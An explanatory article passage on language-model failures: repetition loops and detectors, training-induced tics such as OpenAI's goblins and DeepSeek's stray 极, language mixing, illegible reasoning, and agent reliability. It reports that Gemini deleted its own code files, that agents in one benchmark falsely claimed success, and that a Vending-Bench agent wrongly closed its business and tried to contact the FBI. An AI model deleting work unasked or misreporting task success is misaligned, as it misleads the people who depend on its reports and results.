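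S_i = max(0, S_(i−1) + x_i − r)

Here r is the average score in normal text, so ordinary fluctuations cancel out and only a sustained rise accumulates. With r = 0.5 and invented scores of 0.2, 1.5, 0.1, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5, the running total is 0, 1.0, 0.6, 1.6, 2.6 and 3.6. The system raises an alarm when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row.

On eight models, this method caught 64% to 76% of statement loops, on average about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens before the text began to repeat. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of the answers that didn't loop. The test sets contained roughly equal numbers of looping and non-looping answers, which makes the method look more reliable than it would if loops were rare. For one 14-billion-parameter model, the detector caught 76% of loops with 28% false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 answers looped, it would catch 15 of them and wrongly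 flag 274 others, so only about one alarm in 19 would be genuine. That might be acceptable if an alarm only prompted a closer check, but not if it ended the answer.

In *Word Salad Chopper*, Xie, Zhong and colleagues also use a simple classifier on internal vectors, but theirs detects useless repetition after it has begun. Their program then cuts off the repetition and prompts the model to continue from there.

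### Whether size and distillation matter

Pipis and colleagues conclude that smaller models loop more than larger ones from the same family, and that distilled students loop more than their teachers. Duan and colleagues found no significant link with size or distillation. The two sets of results, as percentages of answers, are easier to compare when the kinds of loop are separate:

| Model | AIME, greedy decoding (Pipis and colleagues) | LoopBench, numerical loops | LoopBench, statement loops |
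|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 76 | – | – |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 49 | 17.1 | 44.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | – | 19.1 | 37.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 37 | 14.0 | 36.0 |
| OpenThinker3 1.5B | 30 | – | – |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 10 | – | – |
| QwQ-32B | 4 | 24.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | – | 18.9 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | – | 22.0 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | – | 26.4 | 4.3 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3 8B (distilled) | – | 9.1 | 6.3 |

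In both the R1-Distill-Qwen and Qwen3 families, statement loops were less frequent in larger models. Numerical loops did not show this pattern, and in Qwen3 they were more frequent in larger models. Counting both types together hides the effect of size. Most of the loops that Pipis and colleagues describe are statement loops, so the studies agree more about the effect of size than their conclusions suggest.

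The evidence on distillation is more mixed. The R1-Distill models had by far the most statement loops, but R1-0528-Qwen3 8B, also a distilled model, had fewer than the ordinary Qwen3 model of the same size. Distillation therefore doesn't cause loops by itself. Pipis and colleagues attribute loops to what the student failed to learn, which is consistent with this result because better training answers could leave the student with fewer errors. However, theirs is the only study that compares a student directly with its own teacher, and it includes only one teacher.

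The rates also depend heavily on the settings and the task. Duan and colleagues used some randomness for the figures in the table. Under the same conditions, R1-Distill-Qwen 7B looped on 2 of the 30 AIME problems from 2025 (about 7%), compared with the 49% it reached with greedy decoding.

Hosted models looped less often. With thinking turned on, Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 4.7% of LoopBench and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5.3%, and neither looped on AIME. The loops were nearly always in numbers. Both models date from 2025, and this research includes no comparable test of the leading hosted models of late 2026.

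### Loops on ordinary requests

People ask chatbots for lists much more often than for hundreds of decimal places. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemma 4 models often loop when asked to list every episode of a television series or all 88 constellations. With thinking turned off, the smallest model looped in seven of eight attempts to list the constellations. In one answer, the first 47 entries were mostly correct and the remaining 41 were all "Volans", though the numbering continued correctly to 88.

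Even the 31-billion-parameter version looped in five of eight attempts to list the episodes of *The Wire* with thinking turned on, and in none with it off. The first explanation by Pipis and colleagues fits these cases well, because the next correct name is hard to recall, while a name already in the list is easy to produce.

Lazaridis and colleagues reduced the loops by changing a small number of the models' internal units, in one case a single neuron. Loops fell from 46 to 12 of 384 answers on requests and random seeds that they hadn't used to choose the changes. Such edits can't supply a missing fact, and with a longer token limit, the larger models' remaining failures were mostly endless self-corrections about facts they couldn't recall, much like the spiral over the seahorse emoji.

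Questions that leave out a necessary fact can also cause loops. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) groups these questions with deliberate attacks, but a careless user could easily send one. When such a question led to a loop, the repetition began after about 4,400 tokens on average. The researchers consider spontaneous loops relatively rare and hard to collect, and didn't test them systematically.

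How often loops occur depends on the model and the request. In Chen and Wang's tests, Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of its answers to prompts that called for structured output, but in none of its answers to prose-writing prompts. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) found that repetition also increased with the length of a model's chain of thought. Qwen3.5-4B had the longest chains of thought and repeated itself most, both on the tasks where it scored worst.

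Users of Google's hosted Gemini models have also reported loops. In the Google developer forum post *Gemini Flash(thinking)/Pro end with meaningless character when temperature is 0*, Long_Peng describes an answer from a Flash model that ran to more than 61,000 tokens and ended in a long stretch of blank space, but doesn't say how much of the answer was blank. The Pro model ended another answer with letters like "PHHP".

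Someone on the forum blamed greedy decoding and suggested raising the temperature to about 0.1. That would change very little. If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.1 gives the likelier one a probability of 98%. Greedy decoding also can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro produced meaningless characters at temperature 1 when Long_Peng asked it to check an output for them. The text it was checking may have triggered the same pattern.

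The best-known Gemini loops came from failed programming tasks. In the summer of 2025, one user's Gemini repeatedly failed to fix a bug and called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species and a series of universes. It then repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times, according to PC Gamer (2025). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173* records similar reports from June to early August. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself a 'failure'* (2025) describes one of them, in which Gemini wrote that it could no longer be trusted and deleted the code files it had made.

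On 7 August, Google's Logan Kilpatrick called the behaviour an "annoying infinite looping bug" and said the company was working on a fix. Google DeepMind later told Ars Technica that it had already made some changes, according to Windows Central (2025). The individual conversations are known only from users' posts, but Google's response confirms the problem. The company doesn't appear to have published a technical cause.

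Gemini's text resembles other loops. Gemini first repeated one sentence pattern with new endings, then a single sentence without change. Duan and colleagues saw a similar progression, in which meaning began to repeat before the exact words did. A run of failed attempts also makes another apology a likely continuation. The explanations for the 41 entries of "Volans" are therefore enough to explain the emotional wording too.

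### Ways to break a loop

The simplest remedy is a *repetition penalty*, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. Chen and Wang show that a penalty with a fixed maximum can fail, because deep in a loop, the next repeated token may outscore the alternatives by more than that maximum. A penalty that grows with each repetition eventually breaks the loop.

DRY, a repetition penalty popular among people who run models locally, grows with the length of the repeated passage. It restarts its count at every line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk to protect formatting. Structured data is full of these characters, so loops in it can escape the penalty. In tests of six models, all 199 loops that survived DRY had at most seven tokens between such characters. Chen and Wang added a second penalty that grows with the number of times a passage has recurred. Across 1,800 structured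 answers from five models, the number of loops that ran to the length limit fell from 150 to zero.

Penalties also suppress repetition that belongs in the text. The DRY penalty lowered accuracy on two mathematics tests by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points because derivations reuse the same expressions. When Lazaridis and colleagues set an ordinary penalty too high, a Gemma model replaced a standard programming command with an invented one and wrote "I cannot help with thus".

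*LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) changes the model's stored context instead of its scores. The program monitors the latest 256 tokens for three signs of a loop: few distinct tokens, text that compresses unusually well, and a run of very confident predictions. If at least two signs appear and the repetition persists, the program deletes the repeated passage from the KV cache, which stores the model's results for earlier tokens. It keeps the start of the prompt, a sparse sample of the older text and some recent text from outside the loop. The model then continues without most of the repetition that kept it looping.

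Xu and colleagues tested LoopGuard on two models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, using prompts designed to cause loops. (They also call these prompts LoopBench, but they are unrelated to Duan and colleagues' 700 problems.) The share of answers that looped fell from 93–100% to 1–3%. A version that pruned the cache all the time still looped in 80% of cases, so the timing of the pruning matters. The main results measure the variety and length of answers, but not their correctness. On a separate question-answering test, LoopGuard scored slightly higher than the unmodified model, which suggests that the deletions did no general harm.

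Developers can also train models to loop less. Liquid AI has a model generate loops, finds the token that begins the first repeat in each, and trains the model to prefer other plausible tokens at that position. The most common of these loop-starting tokens were ordinary words such as "the", "So", "Alternatively" and "Wait". The share of answers with loops fell from 10.2% to 1.4% in an early version of Liquid AI's 2.6-billion-parameter model, and from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5-4B with greedy decoding. Too much of this training made the models worse and often created new loops.

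The method has since spread to much larger models. *Jais 3* (2026) applies it to a family of Arabic-centred models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, partly because one looping answer can stall an agent's entire task.

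## Odd words and habits learned in training

Liquid AI's extra training taught models to loop less, but training can also teach habits nobody intended. These are stored in the weights, so they appear in every faithful copy of the model, whatever the server or settings.

Models often pick up odd words and habits through reinforcement learning, which makes their higher-scoring answers more probable. The score usually applies to the whole answer, so a word that happens to occur in the better answers also becomes more probable, even if it did not help raise the score.

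### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such habit, ChatGPT's growing use of "goblin" and "gremlin", from the first complaints to its probable cause. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and of "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. OpenAI didn't find the increases especially alarming, and it doesn't say how common the words were before the launch.

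The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. At the time, ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", added a system prompt (hidden instructions placed before the conversation) that called for "playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. If the increase had come from an internet trend, the mentions would have been spread more evenly across personalities.

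A prompt that asks for playfulness could by itself lead a model to mention goblins sometimes, but the word had become more common from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying its use. The company used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

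OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it checked or how large the advantage was. The smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 in favour of the creatures. If these words had no effect on the reward and the datasets were independent, at least 16 of 21 would favour the creatures about 1.3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation even in the smallest case. Why this reward favoured goblins over other playful words remains unexplained.

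### The spread to other personalities

The reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, yet ChatGPT also mentioned goblins more often without it. OpenAI tracked these mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, if the share of answers mentioning a goblin tripled from 1% to 3% with the prompt, it might have tripled from 0.01% to 0.03% without it. This explains how the habit could spread beyond the Nerdy prompt while most mentions still came from answers written with it.

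A language model uses the same weights to answer every prompt. A change to those weights that makes "goblin" more probable after one prompt can therefore make it more probable after others, unless training teaches the model to treat those prompts differently.

The parallel increase is good evidence, but not proof, that the habit transferred. Another reward in the same training run could have favoured creature words under all prompts. The audit makes this less likely, since the Nerdy reward was the one that stood out. OpenAI would have to train a second copy of the model without that reward and compare the two to be sure. It reports no such experiment and writes only that the evidence "suggests" transfer.

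GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins even more than GPT-5.4 had, so the habit no longer depended on the prompt. OpenAI had started training it before finding the cause, so the increase could have come from the old reward, the training data, or both.

### How model output becomes training data

Developers often collect answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning and use them for *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which a reward favours a playful style, some of the rewarded answers contain a verbal tic, and the model then writes the tic more often. Some of those answers become fine-tuning examples, which make the tic even more frequent.

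Reuse alone wouldn't make a word spread. If developers picked answers at random, the new examples would contain the word about as often as the model already wrote it. The word gains ground when the selection favours answers that contain it. Suppose that 2% of answers mention a goblin and that these are twice as likely as the others to become training examples. The odds of a goblin then double in each generation of models:

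odds after n generations = 2^n × 0.02/0.98

The share of answers that mention a goblin would rise from 2% to 3.9%, 7.5% and 14% over three generations. Nobody would notice much change in the first generation. Mathematics and coding tests would not detect the change, because the answers would be just as correct.

OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, while most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate. OpenAI gives no estimate of how much of the increase in GPT-5.5 these examples caused, so the loop as a whole remains an inference.

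### Removing the goblins

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. The company also removed the reward that favoured them and filtered creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, and employees who tested the model in Codex noticed the goblins immediately. OpenAI added an instruction for that model to Codex's prompt. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice and banned goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and all other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

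An instruction like this doesn't change the model's weights. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the ban, for users who want the goblins back. Filtering the training data changes what the model learns, but it works only for words that somebody has already identified, and a crude filter would also remove legitimate mentions of frogs. Removing the reward addresses the cause, if OpenAI identified it correctly.

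### The character 极 in DeepSeek's code

Odd words usually do more damage in program code than in a metaphor. In August 2025, users of DeepSeek's new model V3.1 began finding the Chinese character 极, which means "extreme", in the middle of English text and code. In an example from BestHub's *DeepSeek‑V3.1‑Terminus Fixes the ‘Extreme’ Bug and Outperforms Gemini 2.5 Pro*, the model wrote "time.Se极" instead of "time.Second", a standard unit of time in the Go programming language. A program with this mistake won't compile.

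The forum post *Deepseek3.1 bugs* describes damage to file paths. Its author used V3.1 in the code editor Cursor and asked it to add functions to existing files. The character often turned up in the paths, and a path with one wrong character leads to a different file or to none.

Random sampling can't be the whole cause, because 极 appeared even when the software allowed only the highest-scoring token. A serving bug could have raised its score, as one did for the stray Thai and Chinese characters in Claude's answers, so this doesn't prove that the weights were at fault. 极 is also unlikely to be an under-trained token, because it is common in Chinese.

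### Four explanations for 极

*Glitch Token Issue in DeepSeek-R1-0528-AWQ* describes the same character in a *quantised*, or compressed, copy of an older model, DeepSeek's R1-0528. The copy intermittently inserted 极 into English answers when the prompt was very long, for example over 50,000 tokens. The user alexchenyu suspects that compression or a mismatched tokeniser turned an ordinary token, such as one for "St", into 极. Compression fits the intermittent errors better, because it shifts all the token scores slightly and could push 极 into first place where it was already a close second. A mismatched tokeniser would convert the token every time, even in short conversations. Compression doesn't explain why 极 was so close, however. DeepSeek also acknowledged stray characters in its own account of V3.1, so other people's compressed copies can't be the only cause.

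Another suggestion is that 极 stands next to a common token in the vocabulary, and software that is off by one prints it by mistake. This seems unlikely, because an error that shifted every token number would garble the whole text. If the error affected only one token, 极 would always replace the same piece of text, and it is hard to see which piece would fit both the end of "Second" and a variety of file paths. There is also no reason to expect the model itself to confuse neighbouring tokens, because token numbers carry no meaning.

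*Contaminated training data* fits the facts better. If some of the code that DeepSeek used for training already contained a misplaced 极, the model would have learned to write it in similar places, and greedy decoding would not prevent this. The report on R1-0528 suggests that the fault could have passed from one model to the next, much as the goblins may have done, if DeepSeek trained V3.1 on answers from an earlier model that occasionally wrote the character. This is speculation because DeepSeek hasn't published the relevant data, but the company could test it by searching that data for 极 inside English words and code.

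A more specific version of the same idea is that 极 is a *learned stop marker*. Chinese phrases such as "extremely long" begin with 极. If the training examples included long lists or files that someone had cut short with a note containing such a phrase, the model could have learned the character as a sign that the text breaks off. 极 should then appear mainly in long or repetitive passages, and the text should end or skip ahead soon afterwards. The trouble with very long prompts is loosely consistent with this, but the idea doesn't explain a 极 in the middle of "Second".

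### Whether V3.1-Terminus ended the fault

On 22 September 2025 DeepSeek released an updated model, V3.1-Terminus. In the announcement, DeepSeek (2025) promised "fewer CN/EN mix-ups & no more random chars". In the model card, the description published with the weights, DeepSeek wrote only of "reducing" mixed Chinese and English text and occasional abnormal characters. DeepSeek did not mention 极 or give a cause in either text.

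According to the model card, Terminus has the same structure as the older V3, so for people who download the model, the fix must be mostly in the new weights. This is the best available evidence that the fault came from training, but it isn't conclusive, because DeepSeek could have changed the software on its own servers at the same time.

The user who reported the damaged file paths wrote that Terminus fixed them. BestHub describes five timer programs from the new model, all without the stray character, but five is a very small sample. If the fault still affected one program in a hundred, all five would be clean about 95% of the time. A tester would need about 300 programs, all clean, to rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence. The fault probably became much rarer, but no published count shows that it disappeared.

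### Reasoning in two languages

The stray 极 has no meaning in its context. Reasoning models also switch languages in a more orderly way, using whole words or sentences of Chinese and English in the same chain of thought. DeepSeek reported this in R1-Zero, an experimental model it trained with reinforcement learning to reason.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, measured how often this happens. They gave models a Chinese version of MATH-500 and counted the points at which an answer switched between Chinese and English, leaving out formulas:

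| Model | Main training after the first stage | Answers with a switch | Average switches per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 14.8% | 1.98 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Example answers and human ratings | 8.8% | 0.36 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Rewards for correct answers | 77.4% | 7.22 |
| QwQ-32B | Rewards for correct answers | 29.2% | 6.20 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Example answers and human ratings | 8.4% | 0.39 |
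| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Rewards for correct answers | 10.9% | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | The same, plus a reward for keeping to one language | 27.1% | 4.39 |

With English prompts, even QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages in only 0.6% of its answers. Models trained with rewards for correct answers generally mixed languages more. But R1-Zero, which DeepSeek had described as the model that mixed languages, did so less than R1, even though R1 was trained with a reward against mixing. Li and colleagues used greedy decoding, which may explain the difference. The models in the table also differ in more than one stage of training, and the researchers call the link to reinforcement learning preliminary.

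Their clearest evidence for the link comes from versions of one small model saved at successive stages of reinforcement learning. Language mixing increased as training went on. Mixed-language answers also scored better than single-language answers to the same problem, so the training method made mixing more likely. The goblins may have spread in the same way, though they accompanied a playful style rather than correct answers.

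### Whether mixing languages helps

Many of the switches between languages look useful. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote "undefined" in the middle of a Chinese sentence about dividing by zero. The English word is a single token, while the Chinese equivalents take two and are more ambiguous. The model also tended to use English for technical terms such as "polynomial long division". When stuck, it sometimes changed languages completely, but it often still failed to solve the problem.

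Li and colleagues tested whether mixing languages helps by blocking all English words in the answers to Chinese prompts. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 5.6 percentage points, but the model did better on fill-in problems from the Gaokao, the Chinese college entrance exam. The researchers think this is because such problems appear mostly in Chinese in the training text, so the model does worse on them when it switches to English.

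Blocking tokens can force the model into an awkward phrase at any step, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may lower accuracy by itself. They also trained a small classifier to predict which switches would help and used it to allow, block or force them. This raised accuracy by 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 2.9 points on the Gaokao problems. The gains varied between repeated splits of the data, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 2.1 points.

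*Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (Lin and Jurgens, 2026), a broader study of more than 80,000 chains of thought, found more mixed results. Correct answers were more common when models reasoned mainly in English and when their switches between languages kept the right meaning, and less common when they switched very often. In an initial set of about 7,000 chains, smoothly written switches were associated with worse results. For example, answers to Burmese prompts often read naturally but used words with the wrong meaning.

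Most of these results are correlations, although the analysis of the initial set controlled for question difficulty and model strength. The study also found that Arabic, Hindi and Thai prompts often led to reasoning mostly in Chinese. Chinese text in a chain of thought after an Arabic question may therefore be a learned habit rather than a server fault.

Mixing languages doesn't seem wasteful in general, but models don't always switch at the right moment. When DeepSeek rewarded its model for keeping to one language, the reasoning became easier to read but performance dropped slightly. That drop may be worth accepting for text that a person has to check.

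### Reasoning that people can't read

Some models drift away from ordinary wording within one language. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gives a mild example in the style of Anthropic's Claude, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", meaning that only owners can merge. The evaluation group METR uncovered an extreme example in GPT-5's internal reasoning, which included the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions" before moving on to the final steps of a program.

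Such text looks like the word salad from a faulty server, but the final answer can still be right. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study by Jose, in which leading reasoning models did considerably worse once the illegible passages were removed. This suggests that the passages help the model, though nobody can tell how. The deletion itself could also do some harm, because it leaves the model with a chain of thought unlike any it would have written, though von Recum and colleagues found that models can often recover from a damaged step. By contrast, much of the repetition that Word Salad Chopper cuts off is waste.

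Sullivan and Koller explain why reinforcement learning allows this drift. Let x be the question, z the chain of thought and y the correct answer. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the expected reward for a question is the model's probability of getting it right:

sum over z of p(z | x) p(y | x, z)

When training rewards only correct answers, two chains of thought that lead to the correct answer equally often earn the same average reward, even if one is clear English and the other is gibberish. Supervised fine-tuning instead penalises the model for giving a low probability to the example text. Sullivan and Koller prove that this penalty limits how far the model can drift from human language, and that a reward for correct answers alone sets no such limit.

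They also prove that limiting the drift limits the reward, and conclude that readable reasoning may have to be sacrificed for better performance. The proof is weaker support for this than it sounds, because their measure of drift covers the answer as well as the reasoning. Suppose that people answer a question correctly 90% of the time and that a model's reasoning reads exactly like theirs. If the model gives the wrong answer with probability e, its drift is

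0.9 ln(0.9/(1 − e)) + 0.1 ln(0.1/e)

This is about 0.37 for one error in a thousand and 1.06 for one in a million, and it grows without limit as the errors disappear. Under this definition, a model can therefore keep drifting just by being right, with no change in its wording. Sullivan and Koller reply that if human-like reasoning for a wrong answer leads to the right one, its meaning has changed. That may be true, but a change in meaning is not the same as becoming illegible, and they did not test this result experimentally.

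Their experiments did test whether reinforcement learning makes reasoning harder to follow. They trained three base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school arithmetic, five times with each method. They then showed increasingly long parts of each chain of thought, without the question, to three other models, which had to guess the answer the chain led to. The figures below summarise the gap between the two methods, and a negative number means that the reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning:

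| Model | Accuracy, reinforcement learning | Accuracy, fine-tuning | Gap in legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 79% | 63% | 0.02 |

Qwen could already solve many of the problems before this training and mainly had to learn to stop after its answer. Llama and Gemma had to learn the task almost from scratch. Sullivan and Koller conclude that models drift when reinforcement learning teaches them something new.

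The researchers also compared versions with similar accuracy, because the weaker Llama and Gemma models might simply have written more confused reasoning. The gap remained, at −0.28 and −0.18. But with only three small models and one set of problems, the researchers can't separate the effect of a task's novelty from other differences between the models, and none of the models' reasoning became as illegible as GPT-5's.

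Copies of the same model also diverged during training. Llama and Gemma models trained by reinforcement learning were worse than fine-tuned ones at following the reasoning of copies that differed only in the random seed. A second copy of a model therefore can't be relied on to interpret the first one's reasoning.

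## What these failures do to work that nobody is watching

When a chatbot answers with gibberish, the person reading it notices and asks again. In an *unattended workflow*, software acts on the model's output before any person sees it. The model often works as an *agent*, carrying out a long task step by step with tools such as a file system, a browser or a payment service. A fault that would delay a chatbot's user by a few seconds can then affect every later step.

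### How one wrong character spreads

Suppose a shop runs an agent every night to add up the day's sales and save them in a file called sales_latest.csv. A second program reads that file and orders new stock. One night the model puts a stray character into the file name, as DeepSeek's V3.1 did with its users' file paths.

The result depends on whether the agent was opening the file or saving it. If it was opening the file, the computer finds no file of that name, reports an error and stops the run. Somebody sees the error in the morning and repeats the job. If the agent was saving the file, the computer creates a new one under the wrong name and reports success. The second program then opens the old sales_latest.csv, which still holds the previous night's figures, and orders the same goods again. The supplier accepts the order because its format is valid, and the weekly report counts one day's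 sales twice and leaves out another day's.

The same character causes a visible failure in the first case and a silent one in the second. The visible failure ruins one run, while the effects of the silent one keep growing, because each later step correctly processes a wrong input and whoever eventually notices the surplus stock has little reason to suspect a file name.

A wrong value in a data field can be even harder to spot. If a model changes customer number 4471 to 4417, a database can reject the change only if no customer has that number. Otherwise it stores a valid record for the wrong person.

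A later step may also repair the damage. A model that sees both file names could well recognise the stray character as a mistake. But Sinha and colleagues found that errors in the input can lead to further errors, so a chain of model steps can make a fault worse.

### How small rates add up

If each step has a chance f of introducing a fault, and the steps are independent, the share of runs of n steps with at least one fault is

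1 − (1 − f)^n

If each step independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fault, a run of 200 steps has about a 2% chance of at least one (1 − 0.9999^200). A company with 500 such runs a day would have about 10 spoiled runs daily. A developer who tried 20 runs before launch would have a two-in-three chance of seeing no fault.

| Faults per step | 50 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
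| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% | 18.1% | 63.2% |

The table assumes that every fault spoils its run. If later steps repaired nine out of ten faults, the company would have one spoiled run a day instead of ten. Recovery can therefore matter as much as a lower fault rate.

### Why failures arrive together

Many runs share the same servers and all of them share the same model, so the runs are not independent. If they were, the company would have between 4 and 16 spoiled runs on about 95% of days and could plan for that.

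Suppose a server fault spoils half of all runs on one day in 25 and none on the others. The average is still 10 a day, but the company gets 24 clean days and then 250 spoiled runs on the next. A test on a randomly chosen day would usually find nothing. Faults can also affect some customers repeatedly, as when Anthropic's routing kept sending the same people's requests to the wrong servers.

The effect is large even when the link between runs is weak. If any two of N runs have a correlation of ρ, and each has a chance p of being spoiled, the standard deviation of the number of spoiled runs is

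sqrt(N p (1 − p) (1 + (N − 1) ρ))

If each of 500 runs has a 2% chance of failing, the standard deviation of the number of failures is 3.1 when the runs are independent, 7.7 when failures in any two runs have a correlation of 0.01, and 22 when that correlation is 0.1.

Shared causes also weaken the remedy of doing every job three times and comparing the results. If faults were independent, at least two of the three runs would be spoiled in only 0.12% of jobs, or about four jobs a week. On the day of the server fault, each run has a 50% chance of being spoiled, and the chance that at least two of the three are spoiled is also 50%. If the cause is a weakness in the model, such as a glitch token in a customer's name, all three runs may produce the same wrong record, and the comparison would appear to confirm it.

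### Whether agents can repeat a success

Researchers measure the reliability of agents by giving them the same task several times. If an agent has a chance p of success on a task, two common measures for k attempts are

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. For five independent attempts that each have a 90% chance of success, pass@k is 99.999% and pass^k is 59%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes pass@k as a measure of whether retries can rescue a task. But a retry happens only if something detects the failure, so pass^k is the better guide to a workflow with silent failures.

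Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web research and file handling, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline. Their measure of consistency for a single task is

(2p − 1)^2

The consistency score equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0.36 if it succeeds four times in five. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task scores 0.64, while one that always solves the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1. Both have the same accuracy, but only the second agent's owner can learn which tasks to give to someone else.

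Consistency was low in all 15 models, although the researchers set the temperature to 0 wherever the provider allowed it. Over two years of releases, consistency improved much less than accuracy. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each attempt but in different orders.

Rabanser and colleagues injected errors such as failed logins into agents' tools with a probability of 20%, and most models lost little accuracy. Many of them lost more accuracy when the instructions were reworded, even though the meaning stayed the same. An agent can respond to the error message from a failed login, but it gets no such message when it misreads an instruction. The study used only one agent program per benchmark, so other set-ups may give different results.

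*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) examines whether inconsistency in agents that operate a computer's screen comes from randomness, ambiguous instructions or plans that change between attempts. A company can make its instructions clearer without waiting for a better model.

Newer agents still get different results when they repeat the same task. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran five agents five times each on 50 long professional tasks. The share of tasks whose result varied among pass, partial credit and fail ranged from 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 66 tasks carried out by typing commands, agents passed 27% to 42% of tasks on some runs and failed them on others. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 43 of the 66 on its first run, but failed 21 of those at least once in its other four runs.

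In a separate series of runs on 87 of the professional tasks, only 25% of Sonnet 4.6's results changed band. Sediqin and colleagues published both figures, and the difference shows how rough an estimate from five attempts is.

Failures on the 87 tasks were also not independent. Sonnet 4.6 passed 19.3% of all its attempts. If each attempt had independently had that chance of passing, the agent would have passed about 66% of the tasks at least once and 0.03% on all five attempts. It actually passed 28% at least once and 14% all five times. On most tasks, then, it either failed every attempt or passed every attempt, and repeating an attempt helped only with the other 12 tasks.

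An unattended workflow often starts its next step when the agent reports that it has finished. Sediqin and colleagues reran the benchmark's grading program to check those reports on 97 tasks. Confirmed false claims of success ranged from 17 for Claude Opus 5 to 55 for Sonnet 4.6, though about half of Sonnet's were exaggerations with no concrete defect behind them. The check doesn't establish whether the agents knew their claims were false. The tasks are unusually hard, and the agents passed only 15 to 24 of the full 108, so an agent on routine work would have fewer failures to misreport.

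### A simulated vending machine

Benchmarks with separate tasks can't show how an agent's mistakes affect its work over the following months. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, orders goods by email, sets prices and tells a helper program to fill the machine. None of these jobs is difficult. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and uses about 25 million tokens, but the agent sees only the latest 30,000 and any notes it has saved. Its score is its cash plus the value of its unsold goods.

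Each model had five runs, and one person with no experience of the task did it once, for five hours:

| | Average score | Worst score | Fewest items sold in a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 0 |
| The person | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 108 |

Sonnet's average score was far above the person's, but it sold nothing in at least one run. With only one human result, we can't tell how much people's scores vary.

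In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent wrongly believed its goods had arrived. It told the helper to stock the machine, but there was nothing to stock. The agent had also misunderstood the rules and thought it would lose after 10 days without a sale. It looked for a support team that didn't exist, declared the business closed, and then tried to contact the FBI because the simulation kept charging the daily fee. Each step followed from the one before, and checking the storage inventory at the start would have prevented all of them.

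Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and the moment the agent's 30,000-token memory filled up, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation.

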